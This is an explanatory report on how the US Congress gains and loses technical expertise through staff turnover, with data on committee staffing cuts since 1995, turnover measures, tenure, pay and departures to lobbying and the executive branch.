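# Legislative Staff Turnover and Technical Expertise: How Congress Keeps, Borrows and Loses Knowledge of Fast-Moving Technologies

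## Who holds technical knowledge in a legislature?

Members of Congress vote on everything from farm loans to gene editing, but few trained as scientists or engineers. They rely on staff to read the material, meet lobbyists, draft bills and prepare questions for hearings. Staff turnover, the rate at which these people leave, matters a good deal for subjects that change quickly and take a long time to learn, such as cybersecurity, biotechnology and artificial intelligence, because new staff have to learn them from the beginning.

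Most House staff are generalists. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 9,247 people on the House payroll. Of these, 6,680 worked in personal offices, which serve one member each, and 1,170 worked for committees, which each handle bills and investigations in one field, such as agriculture or energy. The rest worked for party leaders or ran the chamber's services. A personal office has about fifteen staff, eight in Washington and the others in the member's home district. Congress as a whole also has permanent, nonpartisan support agencies. The main ones are the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers research questions, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost.

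### One privacy bill and the people behind it

Bills like the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 House bill that would have set national rules for how companies collect and use personal data, usually begin with pressure from outside Congress. For the Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a Harvard team gathered the views of more than 140 former members, staffers, lobbyists and scientists, and heard that voters were asking about data privacy in particular. Those questions go to members' personal offices, where one aide may cover half a dozen subjects. A former staffer told the team that more than 80 percent of work in Congress is reactive, and another guessed that about 90 percent of the material an office receives is unsolicited. These are two people's impressions, but they fit the job, since an aide with so many subjects has little time to look for a neutral expert.

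An aide can ask the Congressional Research Service (CRS), whose analysts write overviews quickly. Because the analysts tend to stay for many years, they can also explain what earlier Congresses tried. Many staffers told the Belfer team that CRS reports on science lack depth, since most of the analysts are generalists too.

Committee staff do most of the drafting. Lenhart (2026), who worked in Congress as a technologist from 2020 to 2023, writes in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that they led the work on the privacy act. Personal office aides phone committee staff to check whether a claim holds up technically or politically, to find out who else would know, or because committee staff can change the text. Lawyers in the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel help put the result into statutory language, and CBO estimates the cost.

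The privacy act got no further than its committee, so no agency wrote rules under it and no committee had to oversee them. As an example of oversight, Lenhart describes a House antitrust subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook in 2019 and 2020. Over 16 months, the subcommittee's staff collected 1,287,997 documents, took submissions from 60 antitrust experts and interviewed more than 240 people. Lenhart recalls that the specificity of the questions caught the four chief executives off guard when they testified in July 2020. She was close to the work and is arguing for more committee staff, so her account of the hearing deserves some caution. The number of documents is easier to verify, and a personal office with eight people in Washington could not have read them all.

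### Three kinds of knowledge

People who complain that Congress does not understand technology tend to conflate three kinds of knowledge. An aide on the privacy act had to understand the technology, such as how companies combine records from different sources and whether removing names prevents people from being identified. The aide also had to know the relevant law and agencies, including which statutes already covered health or children's data and what the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, could enforce. Finally, the aide had to know how to get something done in Congress, including whose objection could kill a bill and when to show the other party a draft.

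Knowledge of the technology is mostly outside Congress, in agencies, universities and companies. Fellows and detailees, specialists who join a congressional office for a limited time, bring some of it in. Nearly all of it is written down somewhere, but Congress has difficulty using it. The Belfer team describes a gap between what Congress receives and what it can absorb. One of its interviewees, a former staffer, doubted that many aides can detect bias on subjects such as biotechnology or social media, where opinion does not split along party lines. Congress also gets a lot of advice from parties with a stake in its decisions. Amazon had 12 lobbyists in Washington in 2009 and 103 in 2018.

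Committee staff, CRS analysts and agency lawyers know the law and the agencies. Much of this knowledge is also written down in statutes, hearing transcripts and CRS reports. The U.S. Code's *Committee staffs* section makes a committee's records the property of Congress and requires the committee to keep them separate from the chair's office files, so a new chair's staff inherits the committee's records. The section does not cover the files of personal offices.

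Knowledge of how to get something done in Congress is the least documented kind. The House of Representatives publishes its formal rules with notes on where each one came from, but there is no published guide to which clauses each senator will trade. Senior committee aides and former aides who now lobby know such things from experience.

A computer scientist who joins a committee brings knowledge of the technology on the first day but may know nothing about moving a bill. The Belfer paper recommends training and mentors for such recruits for this reason. A lawyer with ten years on the committee knows the legislative process but lacks the technical knowledge, and could gain much of it by reading and asking experts. The lawyer is probably harder to replace, because so little of what the lawyer knows is written down.

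### How committees hire, and why elections empty them

Professional committee staff date from the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946. The executive branch had grown enormously during the New Deal and the Second World War, and Congress wanted its own experts to check on it. The aim, in a phrase quoted by the R Street Institute (2018), was "a pure and unbiased stream of information". Each standing (permanent) committee could hire four professionals and six clerks. The professionals were to be appointed permanently and "without regard to political affiliation". They could earn up to $8,000 a year, while the same act raised members' pay from $10,000 to $12,500. The Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the House of Representatives* (2003) reports that the plan had also included a personnel director to find and assess candidates independently of politics. The Senate removed that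 provision, and hiring stayed with the committees.

A committee appointed its staff by majority vote, so the party with more seats could choose all of them despite the rule against hiring by party. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 raised the number of professionals on each committee to six and let the minority party's members pick two. It also renamed the Legislative Reference Service as CRS and widened its duties. In 1974 the House raised its committees' limit to 18 professionals, gave the minority six of them and dropped the rule against hiring by party. The same package promised the minority a third of each committee's staff money on request, but the House withdrew that promise in January 1975, within days of its taking effect.

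The basic House rule now allows each committee 30 professional staff, with up to a third for the minority, and committees can get permission for more. Brudnick (2025) reports in *House Committee Funding* that the parties generally agree the minority should have at least a third of the staff. A committee may still employ nonpartisan staff if most members of each party agree. The Senate's statute still contains the 1946 wording about political affiliation, alongside the minority's right to choose its own staff.

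Because of this split, many committee staff lose their jobs when party control changes. Suppose a committee has 60 staff, 40 working for the majority and 20 for the minority. If the other party wins the House, its allowance rises from 20 to 40 and the losing party's falls from 40 to 20. At least 20 of the losing party's staff must leave, even if they all did excellent work and wanted to stay, and the winning party must hire at least 20 people. Both numbers could be higher, since a new chair may prefer new people throughout. Committee budgets also run for only two years, so each new Congress begins on interim money while the House settles the next budget.

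Petersen's figures may show a trace of this. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most technology bills in the House, had 103 staff in the 2018 directory and 58 in the 2019 one, just after the House passed from Republican to Democratic control. By 2020 it was back to 93. Other committees grew in 2019, though, and gaps in the listings could account for part of the dip. Control of the House is due to pass to the Democrats again in January 2027.

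### The 1995 cut

The largest single loss of committee staff was deliberate. Republicans won the House in 1994, after forty years in the minority, on the Contract with America, which promised to cut committee staff by a third. They wrote the cut into the House rules on the first day of the new Congress. The rules text in the Congressional Record (1995) required the number of committee staff to be "at least one-third less" than in the previous Congress, and the *Section-by-Section Analysis* (1995), also in the Record, said the House meant to reach that level at the outset.

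Supporters thought the bureaucracy had grown too large. In *New House Rules*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, welcomed the package and complained that the number of committees and subcommittees had nearly doubled during the 1970s. The new rules abolished three committees and 25 subcommittees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee System*, they also took away subcommittees' power to hire their own staff, leaving it with the chairs of full committees.

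Petersen's series runs from 1977 to 2023. These are selected years.

| Year | Committee staff | Personal office staff | Leadership staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,891 | 6,556 | 62 |
| 1992 | 2,233 | 6,932 | 106 |
| 1994 | 1,947 | 7,284 | 112 |
| 1995 | 1,258 | 6,502 | 125 |
| 2010 | 1,508 | 7,213 | 228 |
| 2021 | 1,320 | 6,329 | 238 |
| 2023 | 1,170 | 6,680 | 188 |

Committees lost 689 people between 1994 and 1995, or 35 percent. The Republican cuts of 1995 explain only part of the decline in committee staff. The number had already fallen by 286 from its 1992 peak under a Democratic majority, and the one-third rule applied to a single Congress. Every later House could have restored the positions, but none did so fully. Committee staff rose to 1,508 in 2010, then fell to 1,170 in 2023, the lowest number in the series. Lenhart's chart, published in November 2026, also ends with that figure.

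Lenhart argues that the cut moved power from committees to the Speaker's office. Leadership staff doubled between 1994 and 2010, but they had been growing since the 1970s, so the 1995 cut can be only part of the cause. The Senate had no comparable opening-day cut, but Petersen and Wolanin (2023) found in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* that its staff had also shifted away from committees and into senators' personal offices.

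Petersen's counts are rough. They come from House telephone directories, which can miss people or list some who have left, and they include clerks as well as experts. Some of the 1995 fall may be relabelling, because the House reorganised its administration that year and the category covering its officers and officials grew by 297. Since 2020 the method has counted each person once even if two offices list them, which lowers the House total by about 250 a year. None of this is large enough to undo the main finding that committees, where the House's specialists work, have about half the staff they had in 1992.

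### Too few staff, or staff who leave too soon

A legislature can have trouble with headcount (the number of staff posts) or turnover (how often the people in them change), even when the other is fine. Four technology aides who have each served fifteen years remember a lot of past work but cannot cover six bills at once. Twelve aides who all arrived last year can cover the bills, but they will probably repeat their predecessors' mistakes.

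Fixing a staff shortage takes money for more posts and, in personal offices, lifting the legal cap of 18 permanent employees. Staff who leave too soon need reasons to stay, such as better pay. Neither remedy does much for aides who lose their jobs because the House changed hands. Keeping them would take more nonpartisan posts or a more even division of staff between the parties.

Most reformers want more staff. At a House hearing on the end of Chevron deference, the doctrine under which courts had accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, both conservative and liberal witnesses took this view, according to a Roll Call report reposted by the Dreier Roundtable. Without the doctrine, Congress has more reason to write precise laws, and the witnesses wanted more staff to do it. The Belfer paper recommends larger budgets to pay for both more staff and higher salaries.

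On a flat budget, a committee that raises every salary by 10 percent can afford about 9 percent fewer people. House committees other than Appropriations, which has its own funds, together received $180.6 million in each of the fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Brudnick. Their spending limits for 2025 and 2026 total $393.3 million, and most committees got less than they had requested. The Science, Space, and Technology Committee asked for $18.6 million and got $15.2 million, the largest proportional shortfall of any committee.

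## How often do congressional staff leave?

In a normal year, roughly one in five people who work for a House member leave that member's office. Other published figures are much higher or lower, mostly because they measure different things. Nearly all the figures are based on records of what each employee was paid, which the House publishes quarterly and the Senate twice a year. Researchers use these records to work out who left and when. Omar Awan, a former House official who runs a staffing database called HillClimbers, told Roll Call (2026) that the data was "scattered and really, really hard to use".

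### The share who leave each year

Casey Burgat, who studies Congress, calculated a turnover rate for every House member's office from 2001 to 2017. In the R Street Institute's *Congressional staff turnover isn't usually a problem*, he reports that the average was 18.5 percent a year and varied little over the period or between the parties. He found this fairly reassuring, since the rate was 18.3 percent for government jobs in general and 20.6 percent for state and local government outside education.

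The comparison depends on how Burgat calculated turnover. In two snapshots of 2017 for the website LegBranch, he divided the number of people who left an office by the number it had paid at any point in the year. If three people leave an office with 15 posts, and the office fills their posts before December, it has paid 18 people that year, so the rate is 3/18, or about 17 percent. Employment statistics usually divide by average headcount, which gives 3/15, or 20 percent. If the long series uses the same formula as the snapshots, its 18.5 percent would be nearly 23 percent on the usual basis, somewhat higher than the rate for government as a whole.

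Turnover also varies widely between offices. In LegBranch's *Which House offices had the highest staff turnover in 2017?*, the median rate was 18.75 percent, but offices ranged from 5.55 percent (one departure among 18 people) to 50 percent. Fifty members had rates above 35 percent. These figures exclude members who quit during the year, since their offices lost everyone.

Some offices lose far more staff than others year after year. Burgat looked at members with at least five years' service and counted the years in which each one's turnover rate was more than one standard deviation above average, a level that about 84 percent of members fall below. Sheila Jackson Lee of Texas was above it in 11 of 17 years, and Betty Sutton of Ohio in six of seven. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because if every member had a 16 percent chance of a year above that level, only about one in ten thousand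 would have six or more in seven. The Sunlight Foundation (2012), an open-government group, compared House payrolls from the third quarters of 2009 and 2011 and found that 4 of the 21 people in Sutton's office had stayed, the lowest share in the House.

### LegiStorm's turnover index

LegiStorm, the company that cleaned the payroll data for Burgat, publishes its own turnover index. The index adds up the annual salaries of everyone who left an office and divides the total by the salaries the office actually paid that year (LegiStorm, *About Turnover*). In an office with a $1 million payroll, the index would be 0.17 if only a chief of staff earning $170,000 left, and 0.05 if only a staff assistant earning $50,000 left. Burgat's rate would count the two departures equally.

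The index covers only full-time, permanent staff. It leaves out interns, fellows, anyone who stayed less than 30 days and aides shared by several members. Someone who moves from a member's personal office to a committee or leadership office under the same member does not count as having left.

By this measure, 2021 was the worst year for House offices since at least 2001. Departing staff accounted for 28 percent of salaries, up from 18 percent in 2020, which is the often-quoted 55 percent jump (Axios, 2022). Some of that jump may reflect unusually low turnover in 2020, when the pandemic gave people reason to stay put. Turnover fell by 8 percent in 2022, after the House raised office budgets and set a minimum salary, but that year was still the second-worst (Hetrick, 2023, *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*). It fell by another 4 percent in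 2023, which tied for third-worst (Hetrick, 2024, *House Democrats made thousands more than Republicans last year, data shows*). Applying those percentages to the 2021 level gives about 26 percent for 2022 and 25 percent for 2023, so most of the rise had not reversed.

LegiStorm (2026) gives average turnover for 2025 as 0.72 in House offices and 0.29 in Senate offices. The House figure is two and a half times the 2021 record, which is hard to believe. LegiStorm compiled the figures on 13 January 2026, before the House had published its payroll for the last quarter, and warns that its current-year numbers run high for this reason. It counts a full year's salary for each person who left, but divides by only the salaries published so far. If the missing quarter were the only problem, the final House figure would be about 0.54.

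Offices that close early in the year could explain some of the rest. If a member resigns at the end of January, the office has paid one month of salaries but lost staff whose annual salaries equal a full year's payroll, so its index is 12. Five such offices would raise the average across 435 offices by about 0.14, if LegiStorm includes them. The new Trump administration also hired many Republican aides in early 2025, and Republican House offices had nearly 75 percent more turnover than Democratic ones.

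The Senate's figure follows its fiscal year, which ends in September, so its records are usually complete by January. Comparing 0.72 with 0.29 therefore exaggerates the gap between the chambers. Senate turnover also fluctuates from year to year. *Senate Republicans suffered worse staff retention rates last year* (Hetrick, 2024) found that turnover in Republican senators' offices rose 33 percent in fiscal 2023 while Democratic turnover fell 14 percent. LegiStorm warns in *Worst Bosses?*, its ranking of members by turnover, that one-year figures are particularly unreliable.

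### How long staff have been in their jobs

The Congressional Research Service measured tenure instead of departures. Its analysts listed everyone who held a given post on 31 March of each year from 2006 to 2016 and worked out how long each person had held it. They did this separately for House members' offices, House committees and Senate committees. The table gives selected results, averaged over the eleven years.

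| Post | Mean years in post | Median years in post | Under one year | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative correspondent, House member's office | 1.1 | 0.8 | 60.5% | 1.6% |
| Staff assistant, House member's office | 1.7 | 0.9 | 52.4% | 8.5% |
| Legislative assistant, House member's office | 1.7 | 1.2 | 41.0% | 5.0% |
| Legislative director, House member's office | 2.3 | 1.7 | 33.6% | 11.7% |
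| Chief of staff, House member's office | 3.7 | 2.8 | 21.6% | 29.5% |
| Counsel, House committee | 2.4 | 1.8 | 31.9% | 12.1% |
| Professional staff member, House committee | 2.7 | 2.0 | 30.5% | 17.9% |
| Professional staff member, Senate committee | 3.5 | 2.3 | 25.0% | 27.9% |

Legislative assistants handle most of the policy subjects in a personal office, and half of them had held the title for less than about 14 months. By comparison, the House antitrust investigation of the big technology companies took 16 months. Committee professionals had been in their jobs longer, especially in the Senate, where more than a quarter had served at least five years.

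These figures understate experience. Recorded tenure restarts at zero when a legislative assistant becomes legislative director, even in the same office, and when someone leaves the House and later returns. The tables also include only service up to the day of the count, and most staff would have stayed for some time after it.

Over the period, median tenure in post held steady for 13 of the 16 posts that the analysts studied in House members' offices and rose by at least six months for the other three, including chief of staff. It rose for nine of 13 posts in House committees. Among 15 posts in Senate committees, it rose for four and fell for four. The House figures fit poorly with Hetrick's account, in which House retention began a slow decline in about 2009, because the index gives the most weight to well-paid people such as chiefs of staff.

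The tables stop in 2016. In 2022, CRS revised *Congressional Staff* (Petersen and Eckman, 2020), its list of publications on congressional staff, dropping the tenure reports and keeping those on pay and staff numbers.

The best-known figure for total time spent working in Congress comes from the Congressional Capacity Survey, which questioned nearly 800 staff in 2017 and 2019. Furnas and LaPira's *Congressional Brain Drain* reports an average tenure on Capitol Hill of 3.1 years. This looks inconsistent with Burgat's rate. If 18.5 percent of staff left every year, and everyone were equally likely to leave, the people in an office at any moment would have served there for nearly five years on average. Part of the gap is probably due to who was counted, since Burgat's rate includes caseworkers and other district staff, who tend to stay in their jobs longer than legislative assistants. Offices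 also close when a member leaves, and a newly elected member may hire people with no experience of Congress. The survey average may also depend on which staff responded.

### Moving is not the same as leaving Congress

Burgat found in LegBranch's *How do congressional committee staff turnover rates compare to personal staff turnover?* that committee staff left their offices more often than aides in personal offices did in 2017, contrary to the usual assumption. He also traced how many of those who left had taken another job in Congress. Multiplying the committee turnover rate by the share of leavers who had not gives a rough estimate of the share of committee staff who left Congress altogether.

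| 2017 | Left the office (median) | Of these, stayed in Congress | Left Congress (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 21.4% | 63% | 8% |
| House members' offices | 18.5% | 44% | 10% |
| Senate committees | 21.5% | 63% | 8% |
| Senators' offices | 16.9% | 69% | 5% |

By this estimate, a smaller share of staff left Congress from House committees than from House members' offices. Burgat's rate includes aides who move from one member to another, even though they still work for Congress. Treating Congress as one employer lowers the House rate to 10 percent, or perhaps 13 percent with the usual denominator, well below the 18.3 percent for government.

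Later figures also suggest that moves within Congress outnumber exits. LegiStorm (2024) counted about 2,600 people who left Congress in 2023 and about 3,500 who changed offices. Its 1,800 House exits were about a fifth of the House payroll, roughly twice the share my table's estimate suggests for 2017. Turnover had risen by 2023, and LegiStorm's count may include part-time and short-term staff.

When an aide moves to another job in Congress, some kinds of knowledge remain useful and others may not. A committee aide who has spent four years on data security and takes a job with a senator still knows how to get a bill through Congress, and the aide's contacts at the Federal Trade Commission may still be useful. But if the new job is mostly farm policy, the technical knowledge goes unused, and the old committee has to find someone else.

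Neither chamber changed hands in 2017, so the committee figures for that year don't reflect a change of majority. The Sunlight Foundation's comparison of 2009 with 2011 covers the Republican takeover of the House. The average member's office kept 64 percent of its staff over those two years. The Energy and Commerce Committee kept 50 of 114 people, or 44 percent, and the Science Committee kept 31 of 65. The change of majority alone should have left about two-thirds of each committee's staff in place, but every committee fell short of that except the Joint Committee on Taxation. It kept 82 percent of its staff, who are nonpartisan and serve both parties. The House also cut its own spending by 5 percent in 2011, so some people probably lost their jobs to budget cuts.

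In the same study, personal offices kept 76 percent of their policy staff over the two years, compared with 64 percent of staff in all posts. This is consistent with the short time legislative assistants spend in that post, because an assistant promoted to legislative director stays in the office. However, most offices had only a handful of policy staff, and Kucinich of Ohio, who had one of the highest overall retention rates in the House, lost two of his three.

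### What 18.5 percent a year adds up to

If the same share r of an office's staff leaves every year, the share of the original staff remaining after t years is (1 − r)^t. At 18.5 percent a year, an office of 15 would have about 12 of its original people after one year, 10 after two, and five or six after five (0.815^5, or 36 percent). Half would be gone after ln 0.5 / ln 0.815, or about 3.4 years. At 35 percent a year, half would be gone after about 1.6 years.

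The formula predicts that 66 percent of staff will remain after two years, close to the 64.2 percent who did in the Sunlight data. The constant rate therefore works well for the average office over a short period, but it is less reliable over longer periods because it gives everyone the same chance of leaving every year.

In a real office, junior staff leave much faster. If five of the 15 are juniors with a 40 percent chance of leaving each year, and the other ten each have a chance of about 8 percent, the office's turnover rate is still 18.5 percent. But after five years, seven of the original 15 would be left, or 47 percent instead of 36. Most of the turnover happens repeatedly in the same few posts. This is better for keeping knowledge than the average suggests, provided the office's technology expert is one of the ten.

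Elections, by contrast, empty whole offices at once. By 13 August 2026, at least 70 House members and 13 senators were already not returning the following January (de Guzman and Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Congress Is Headed for a Massive Turnover*). At about 15 staff each, the 70 House offices alone employ around 1,050 people, before counting any further losses in the November election. At the end of November, Newhouse (2026), in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*, described the hiring that follows. Some aides to departing members will find jobs in new offices, but their old office's shared knowledge will be lost.

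### Interns doing staff work

Turnover measures leave out interns, which matters more now that there are more of them. Awan, who spent more than 22 years with the House's Chief Administrative Officer, sorted thousands of House payroll job titles into a few types of work and tracked them day by day. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, he reports that more than 5,750 interns worked in members' offices in 2025. Members' offices had about one intern for every ten staff in 2020 and two for every ten by 2025. Interns and other temporary staff now make up about 19 percent of these offices' working capacity, compared with 21 percent for legislative staff.

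The number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and similar aides fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025, a drop of 16 percent. Offices now advertise for press and legal interns in the autumn and spring as well as the summer. Awan thinks flat budgets are probably part of the reason, and that interns are taking over work that permanent junior staff used to do. The figures are consistent with this, but they cannot prove that any particular intern replaced an assistant.

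If Awan is right, turnover could appear to fall while offices become less stable. An office might have 12 experienced staff, of whom 1.2 leave in an average year, and three staff assistants who each stay two years. It would lose 2.7 of its 15 people a year, or 18 percent. If it replaced the three assistants with interns, the official rate would drop to 10 percent because interns aren't counted, but the people answering the phones would change every few months. Since 2009, only 13 percent of interns have stayed in the House or returned to it.

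Fellows are even harder to track. Outside organisations usually pay them, so House payroll records often don't include a specialist who spent a year writing an office's AI bill.

### Is this turnover unusual?

Furnas and LaPira are alarmed by the 3.1-year average and by their other findings. Of the staff they surveyed, 43 percent planned to leave by the end of the then-current Congress, and about 65 percent within five years. Most aides who manage policy subjects had only one or two years' experience on the Hill.

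Burgat considers turnover ordinary except in a minority of badly run offices. At Burgat's rate of 18.5 percent a year, 64 percent of an office would leave within five years, almost exactly the share of staff who told Furnas and LaPira that they planned to leave. The match is partly a coincidence, because the survey asked about leaving Congress, not just an office, and plans often change. Still, much of the disagreement between Burgat and Furnas and LaPira is about whether losing two-thirds of an office in five years is acceptable. Lowande and Birdsong (2024), in *Presidential Capacity*, add that many of the signs cited as evidence that Congress lacks capacity also apply to the White House, which suggests that short careers are common in political offices generally.

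Burgat has the better case on the overall rate, at least up to 2017. Since 2021 the index has been well above its earlier level, and we can't tell from his data how much of the increase will last. Even an ordinary rate may be too high for technical work. A new staff assistant can learn to run the front desk in a few weeks, but someone taking over a committee's work on cybersecurity may need a year or two to learn the technology and the agencies. The median committee professional had been in the job for about that long.

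Congress does little to track staff turnover. Omar Awan told House appropriators in March 2026 that offices set pay and staffing year by year without a reliable benchmark (Awan 2026, *Testimony of Omar Awan*). Published turnover measures also don't show which subjects aides cover. A committee that kept nine-tenths of its staff could have one of the lowest turnover rates in Congress even if it had lost the only person who understood encryption.

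## Why do staff leave, and what has been tried to keep them?

Many congressional staff leave by choice, for better pay, shorter hours or a more senior job. Others lose their jobs when their member retires or loses an election, or when the other party takes over their committee. A raise might persuade an aide to turn down a job at a lobbying firm, but it can't prevent these involuntary departures.

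### When the member leaves

*Expertise acquisition in Congress*, by Fong, Lowande and Rauh, used payroll records to follow staff through every congressional election from 2010 to 2018. In the median office of a re-elected member, 68 percent of the people who worked there in the election year were still working somewhere in Congress at the end of the following year. That share was 30 percent if the member lost and 39 percent if the member retired, although the paper's introduction gives 30 percent for both. In the election year itself, all three kinds of office kept between 80 and 84 percent of their staff, so the gap appeared only after the election.

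Offices that lose elections may differ in other ways from offices that win, so the researchers also looked at close races in 2014, 2016 and 2018, where the incumbent took between 45 and 55 percent of the vote. The comparison is fairer there because luck partly decides who wins. Staff of narrow losers had about 56 percent higher odds of leaving Congress the next year. The effect is much larger in the raw figures, where 30 percent against 68 percent means the odds of having left were about five times as high. The researchers consider the close-race estimate conservative, because staff whose member is plainly going to lose have more time to find work elsewhere.

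Even so, most of the people who leave Congress probably work for members who stay. The current Congress has had the most House retirements in over three decades (Brookings, 2026). By August 2026, 70 House offices with about 1,050 staff were already due to close. If those staff follow the usual pattern for retirements, about 640 will have left Congress by the end of 2027. The other 365 offices employ about 5,475 people, and about 1,750 of them would leave over the same period even if all their members had won in November. By this rough estimate, nearly three-quarters of the departing staff would come from offices where the member kept the seat. Some of them will have been fired, but most will have had at least some choice.

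### Why staff choose to go

When the House surveyed its workforce in 2023, staff who were considering other jobs most often gave better pay and benefits as the reason. In the same survey, only 58 percent thought their salary covered their living expenses, and 43 percent often felt burnt out, according to *The Road to Fair Pay* by Issue One, a group that campaigns for higher staff pay. Issue One also cites a Congressional Management Foundation survey of senior staff, in which 81 percent felt overwhelmed by the job and 84 percent were frustrated that they couldn't achieve as much as they would like.

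In *Polarization and the Ties That Bind*, Brant (2024) used interviews and a survey of staff in the 2017–2018 Congress. She found instead that staff were more likely to leave because polarisation made the work less satisfying, not because of low pay.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. People asked why they would take another job will mention money, because most other jobs pay more. But they knew roughly what Congress paid when they joined, so low pay alone may not explain why one aide leaves this year and a colleague on the same salary stays. Brant's survey predates the 2022 pay rises and measured plans to leave, which people often change. If she is right, though, raising salaries will keep fewer people than reformers hope.

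Polarisation may also indirectly cause aides to lose their jobs. Brookings attributes some of the 2026 retirements to newer members' frustration with a toxic partisan atmosphere, and when those members leave, their staff have to look for work.

Limited chances of promotion also contribute to turnover. A House member's office has one chief of staff and usually one legislative director, so a legislative assistant who wants to move up may have to either wait for a colleague to leave or take a job elsewhere.

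### What the policy jobs pay

The table gives median 2025 pay for the House posts that matter most for technical policy, with two others for comparison. All figures are in 2026 dollars, and the changes are after inflation. Figures for members' offices come from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026), and those for committees come from its companion report.

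| Post | Median pay, 2025 | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant, member's office | $61,643 | +13.8% |
| Legislative assistant, member's office | $80,110 | +10.9% |
| Legislative director, member's office | $122,657 | +5.8% |
| Chief of staff, member's office | $190,046 | −7.3% |
| Professional staff member, committee | $129,509 | −1.2% |
| Counsel, committee | $149,718 | −1.9% |
| Senior professional staff member, committee | $174,664 | −5.2% |

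The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median US wage in May 2024 at $124,910 for information security analysts and $133,080 for software developers, or about $132,000 and $140,000 in 2026 dollars. A legislative assistant who handles cybersecurity earns about 40 percent less than the typical security analyst, while a committee professional earns about the same as that analyst.

Comparing committee pay with national medians makes it look somewhat more competitive than it is. The medians include people in much cheaper places than Washington, and a committee needs someone better than the median to question an AI company's engineers. Experienced engineers at the largest technology companies can earn far more than $228,000, the legal maximum for House staff in 2026.

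The pay figures also leave out anyone who quit, joined or was promoted partway through the year, because the Congressional Research Service (CRS) counts only staff who held the same job in the same office for the whole calendar year. The table's committee figures rest on small samples of 37 professionals and 14 counsels. CRS put median pay for professional staff on Senate committees at $111,404 in fiscal 2024, 18 percent less than a year earlier after inflation. A drop that large probably has more to do with who was in the sample than with any cut in pay.

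### Where the leavers go

Between 40 and 45 percent of the staff whom Furnas and LaPira surveyed in 2017 and 2019 expected their next job to be in the private sector. The survey's *Congressional Capacity Brief* reports that about half of that group wanted to become lobbyists, which is roughly one in five of all the staff surveyed.

In 2025, a record 866 members and staff moved from Congress to lobbying through the "revolving door," and 125 lobbyists moved the other way, according to LegiStorm. The previous record was 777 in 2007, just before Congress passed the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, which made it harder for former members and staff to lobby. Some people may have left early to avoid the new rules.

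The 2025 count was 60 percent higher than the 2024 count, partly because moves to lobbying usually slow down in a presidential election year and pick up the year after. The count also grows as records arrive. In January 2026, LegiStorm (2026) had found 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025. The figure of 866, published a month later, includes former members. LegiStorm ranks Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, first among senators by the number of former aides who have gone into lobbying, with 113. Some of his former aides now lobby for AI companies (Jacobin's *Chuck Schumer’s Former Aides Now Lobby for Corporate America* (2026)).

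Research on lobbyists' earnings suggests that firms pay more reliably for contacts than for expertise. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator brought in 24 percent less revenue as soon as that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so the drop came from losing access.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found that lobbyists tend to follow the politicians they know. When a politician moves to a committee that covers a different subject, the lobbyist often starts working on that subject too. The paper also found a group of experts whom politicians of both parties listen to, but the pay premium for connections was more consistent than the premium for expertise.

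Contacts lose value as former colleagues leave Congress, so an aide who plans to use them as a lobbyist has a reason to leave while they are current. A specialist with little interest in politics has less to offer a lobbying firm. Technology companies and agencies are more likely to compete for that person. LegiStorm's lobbying count would not include someone who left Congress to write software.

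Staff also leave for the executive branch, especially when a new president has thousands of jobs to fill. In 2021, when Joe Biden took office, House Democrats lost 24 percent more staff than Republicans by LegiStorm's salary-weighted measure (Fortune, 2022). Wilkins, in *Staff Departures Hit Two-Decade High as Congress Seeks Fixes*, suggested that the new administration's hiring and the number of retiring Democratic members both contributed. In 2025, 78 of the 100 House members with the highest turnover were Republicans. LegiStorm attributes much of this to Republican members of Congress who took executive branch posts early that year.

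Losing aides to the executive branch may do Congress less harm than losing them to lobbying, because an aide who spends four years at an agency learns how it works and could come back. Newhouse reports that lawmakers and people who study Congress are now encouraging former federal employees to apply for the jobs that the midterm elections opened up, arguing that they can improve oversight. Few of these applicants will be returning congressional aides, but they know the agencies.

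### The 2022 pay measures

House staff pay had been under pressure for more than a decade before 2022. Congress cut members' office budgets between 2010 and 2013 and barely raised them for several years after. The maximum salary in a member's office stayed at $168,411 from 2009 to 2019, and inflation reduced its value by about 16 percent. In 2021 Speaker Nancy Pelosi raised the maximum to $199,300, which allowed aides to earn more than members, whose salary is $174,000. Bloomberg Government's *House Boosts Maximum Pay for Hill Staff Above Lawmaker Salaries* noted at the time that the higher maximum might make no difference to most staff.

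In March 2022, Congress increased the budget for House members' offices by 21 percent, to $774 million. In May, Pelosi announced a minimum salary of $45,000 for full-time staff, which took effect in September, and raised the maximum salary again, to $203,700, to match the Senate's.

Low pay became rarer, especially in the House. Issue One calculated the share of Washington-based staff who earned less than a living wage, meaning enough to cover basic needs for a single adult without children. Between 2021 and 2023, that share fell from about 11 percent in both chambers to 2.8 percent in the House and 7.6 percent in the Senate, which had no minimum salary. Among staff assistants, it fell from 62 to 20 percent in the House and from 56 to 40 percent in the Senate. The Senate is a reasonable control group because its staff live in the same city and faced the same inflation. The comparison is good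 evidence that the House measures raised the pay of its junior staff, though it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the minimum salary and how much from bigger budgets.

Average pay rose most in junior positions. Between 2021 and 2022, it rose by 16 percent after inflation for staff assistants, 9 percent for legislative assistants and 1.5 percent for chiefs of staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes in Pay for Selected House Member Staff Positions, 2021-2022* (2023).

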